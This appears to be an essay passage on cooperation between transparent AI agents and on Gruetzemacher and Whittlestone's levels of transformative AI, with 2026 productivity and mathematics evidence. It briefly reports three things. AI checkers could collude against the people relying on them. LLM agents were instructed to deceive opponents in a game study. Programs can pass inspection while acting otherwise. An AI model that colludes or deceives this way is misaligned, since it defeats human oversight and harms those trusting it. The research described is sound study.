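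Sauerberg and Oesterheld improve on earlier methods by allowing payments. Their players replace a dangerous game with a "token game", which has the same strategic structure but better payoffs, and commit in advance to carry out its result. In one version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve, each player loses 9 in a collision. The token version reduces that loss to 2 without lowering any other payoff. Nobody has to predict who would have swerved, because the players should approach both games in the same way. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made such improvements substantially more common and larger than they were under earlier methods. The players must be able to make binding promises to pay.

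### Checking what the other agent will do

All these schemes assume that the program on display is the one that will act. Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants, pure program equilibria can produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing the program from outside doesn't necessarily help, because a player can submit one that behaves well on the test inputs and differently on everything else.

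DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, as one way to carry out conditional commitments. These suit payments better than AI agents running on their owners' private servers, where the other side would still need proof of which program was in use. But partial information may be enough for some cooperation. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about each other. The researchers also see a risk that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against the people relying on them.

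Another objection is that an agent may be completely open and still impossible to understand. A trained neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the network will do in a new situation. One reply is to infer the agent's intentions from its actions, as learning tit-for-tat does, and accept some mistakes. Another is to have agents act through short programs that others can read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes the second approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. Its success depends on how well language models can read strategic code.

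### Language models as players and judges

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments, and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every identifier, so it was evidently following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name. But an error rate of about one in eight on a yes-or-no question would be uncomfortable if a mistake meant cooperating with an exploiter, and the models did worse on programs that used randomness.

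The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as in the illustration above (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. Before each new stage, the agents could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Other agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated how a mixed population would evolve, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

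This is weaker support for Clifton's approach than it may seem, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of transparency from that of repetition. Repetition can sustain cooperation without any transparency. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they increasingly relied on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of play.

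Glass replaced the code with ordinary English. In a tournament reported in August 2026, nine short strategies took turns either splitting 60 units equally with another strategy or keeping everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the strategy in charge would do. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, scored highest with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything scored 40.4. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result doesn't depend much on which model is the judge.

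It may depend on having a judge at all. When Mirror meets itself, its rule allows both sharing and taking, and Claude chose sharing. Glass acknowledges that this choice comes from the arena, not the strategy. The judge also applied each text as written, so no strategy could display one rule and follow another.

Even under these favourable conditions, two of the three best strategies punished each other. One refused to share with anyone who rewarded selfish players, including the unconditionally generous. The other refused to share with anyone who would take from the generous. Both cooperated conditionally, and the judge could read both texts in full, but they differed on whom a cooperator should punish.

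## Ross Gruetzemacher on what counts as transformative AI

Ross Gruetzemacher, then a PhD candidate and data scientist, spoke about how much AI must change society to count as transformative. According to the talk's published description, transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a major societal transition. Gruetzemacher proposed a separate category, radically transformative AI (RTAI), and discussed whether to expect a period of TAI before RTAI. The answer affects how a movement with limited money should prepare for AI's most extreme effects, because a society that went through TAI first would have some warning.

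The description gives no criteria. Gruetzemacher set out the argument in a paper of the same name with Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge. They submitted it on 27 November 2019, more than five weeks after the conference. The criteria below come from the revised version, *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022), which draws partly on research from 2020 and 2021 that the talk could not have covered.

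### How large a change

The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by its effects on the world. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry contrasts it with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which refer to what a system can do. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined it for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI might lack many human abilities and still qualify, for example by greatly speeding up science.

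Most readers underestimated how much the industrial revolution changed the world. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the two world wars or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

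Other researchers have defined transformative AI differently. In his 2018 research agenda for AI governance, Allan Dafoe referred to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. That wording sets no minimum size, and could cover a shift in military power that hardly affected daily life. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe again used the industrial revolution as the comparison in their 2019 survey of American opinion. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee required AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work, but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a threshold.

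Their survey shows how much the threshold matters. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences about when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5 per cent of these tasks. The median forecasts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to do half of them by 2028 and 99 per cent of them by 2068. Two people who agree about technical progress could therefore expect "transformative AI" 40 years apart if one sets the threshold at half of tasks and the other at 99 per cent.

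The survey also covered only what AI would be able to do, whereas the definition requires AI to replace people. In Ding's account, electricity took decades to spread through industry, which suggests that the delay between capability and replacement can be long.

### Three levels

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start by defining a transformative change as irreversible, meaning that society could not realistically undo it. But small changes can also be irreversible. The QWERTY keyboard layout, for example, has been in use for nearly 140 years and is very unlikely to change, although many people consider it inefficient. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions, breadth (how many aspects of life a technology changes) and extremity (how large the change is for its period).

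| Level | Criteria | Historical comparison | How AI might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Widespread AI surveillance; drone swarms |
| TAI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Larger language models; systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
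| RTAI | The criteria for TAI, plus radical change in measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant work, or automate much of science |

Electricity meets the criteria for TAI because it permanently changed almost every aspect of life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a pervasive rise in economic productivity as a key indicator of this level. They put electricity a level below the industrial revolution because a technology can spread everywhere without causing the kind of break in long-run living standards that followed that revolution.

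The industrial revolution fits less well because it wasn't a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that there is no clear evidence that any one technology has ever caused change on that scale. Later in the paper, they say that steam power drove the industrial revolution, at least initially, and that the domestication of plants did the same for the agricultural revolution. Both statements can be true if steam started a process that needed many other inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be unusual because one underlying method produces a cluster of technologies.

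The 2019 paper had only two levels, TAI and RTAI. Neither obviously fits something like nuclear weapons, which changed warfare permanently but had much less effect on other parts of life. The narrow level also covers AI that already exists. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of the state. They thought researchers had neglected the large area between the immediate problems of AI and the arrival of human-level machines, and they hoped to draw attention to it.

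The levels measure how lasting and extensive a change is, not how bad it is, so a low level doesn't mean that AI is doing little harm. Consistent with their definition, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems from the scheme, because society has made a lot of progress on such problems, which makes them reversible to a significant degree.

They left open whether TAI will come before RTAI. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to more broadly transformative technologies, so a lower level need not develop into a higher one. A sudden technical leap could also bring radical change without smaller changes beforehand as a warning. They considered RTAI more speculative than TAI, which they thought might plausibly arrive within a decade. If it spread much faster than electricity had, businesses might not have time to find new uses for the workers it displaced.

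### Can anyone apply the levels in advance?

A definition based on effects seems to work only in hindsight, which was also Drezner's complaint about Ding's theory. An observer in 1810 could not have measured what steam power would do to living standards a century later. Yet Muehlhauser suggests that the transformation may already have been almost guaranteed by 1810. If AI follows the same pattern, governments that wait for measurable effects may act too late to influence them.

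Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to avoid the problem by classifying a technology according to its potential. This is only a partial solution, because a claim about potential is very hard to refute. Karnofsky has a better reply. Besides the historical comparison, he gave a more detailed definition that includes tests of capability. AI would pass one test if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. It would have to do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Researchers could check this before the economy had changed.

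Another of Karnofsky's tests is whether AI could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a new technology. This again requires some hindsight, since the technology must eventually be credited with a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky also accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. AI might be able to do half of the world's paid work and still change little for years if laws, habits or the cost of reorganising a business kept people from using it.

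The boundaries between the levels are also vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify surveillance as a narrow application, but acknowledge that it could have much wider effects if it led to a robust authoritarian regime. Some vagueness is tolerable because the central cases, such as drone swarms and the domestication of plants, are easy to tell apart. The separate dimensions also help people find out what they disagree about. For example, one person may think AI will affect only a few industries, while another expects it to affect all of them slightly.

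A more serious weakness is that the levels are defined as if breadth and extremity increase together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge possible exceptions but set them aside for practical reasons. The scheme therefore has no proper place for a technology with extreme effects in one small field, which roughly describes AI now.

### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Language models, one of the two routes to TAI that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested, have become the main one. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI appears to qualify as a general purpose technology because it is spreading, improving and prompting related inventions. They think it will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity.

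Most companies, however, still use AI lightly or not at all. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that about 41 per cent of individuals in a separate survey that November used generative AI for work. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The measured productivity gains were smaller than the ones the executives perceived.

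The productivity figures do not yet show the pervasive rise expected of TAI. The 3.6 per cent in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 per cent. Productivity outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent over the full year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

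That is an ordinary figure by historical standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates that American productivity has also grown by 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small group of industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI tended to improve faster, but this explained little of the overall change.

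The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, looks like the best evidence for an AI effect, but its productivity growth has risen by about the same proportion as the whole economy's. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that output per worker in the sector rose 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, against 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. The averages since 2010 were 7.68 and 1.22 per cent a year, so both were growing at about 1.8 times their usual rates. The sector's increase was much bigger in percentage points, but the sector employs only 1.8 per cent of workers.

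Some economists read the national figures more favourably. In March 2026, aleximas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the data was beginning to show gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The industry data fit their view better for now, although most of their analysis dates from June and AI use is growing quickly.

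### Mathematics and research

AI has had far more dramatic effects in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by one of its internal systems, that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. At a singularity, the equations no longer give a sensible answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, for about 90 years.

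OpenAI's work on the Millennium Problem took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Mathematicians were divided between excitement and concern that AI would weaken human understanding of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) stated the result as fact in its headline but also reported controversy around it.

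Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. People at OpenAI also chose the problem and set the system to work on it. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can pass Karnofsky's test for scientists, which covers everything needed to develop a new technology. Even so, Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development more generally. They cite the use of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and of coding tools in AI research.

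### Which level the evidence supports

AI in late 2026 is narrowly transformative if judged by the changes it has already made. Mathematicians are very unlikely to go back to working without it, and the same may be true of software developers. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's wording refers to potential, and by that standard AI already qualifies as transformative AI (TAI) because it has the characteristics of a general purpose technology. The evidence for radically transformative AI (RTAI) is much weaker by either standard, and rests mainly on the possibility that the progress in mathematics will extend to the rest of science.

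Several years of productivity growth well above 2.1 per cent would be good evidence that AI had become transformative in practice, if the gains reached most industries, including manufacturing, and were largest where companies used AI most. Productivity grew at a rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, but one quarter is far too short a period to judge by. If that rate continued, output per hour would double in about 20 years, compared with 33 years at 2.1 per cent.

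RTAI would probably show up in the national accounts too late to be a useful warning, so researchers would need to track AI's capabilities. One useful measure would be the share of paid tasks that AI can do unaided at about the cost of a human worker. The median respondent in Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey expected AI to be capable of 60 per cent of human tasks by 2028, and researchers could now test that forecast on real work. A second measure would be how often AI takes an experimental project from the first hypothesis to a working technology without human help. If that became common while most companies still made little use of AI, radical change could begin before TAI's broad economic gains arrived.
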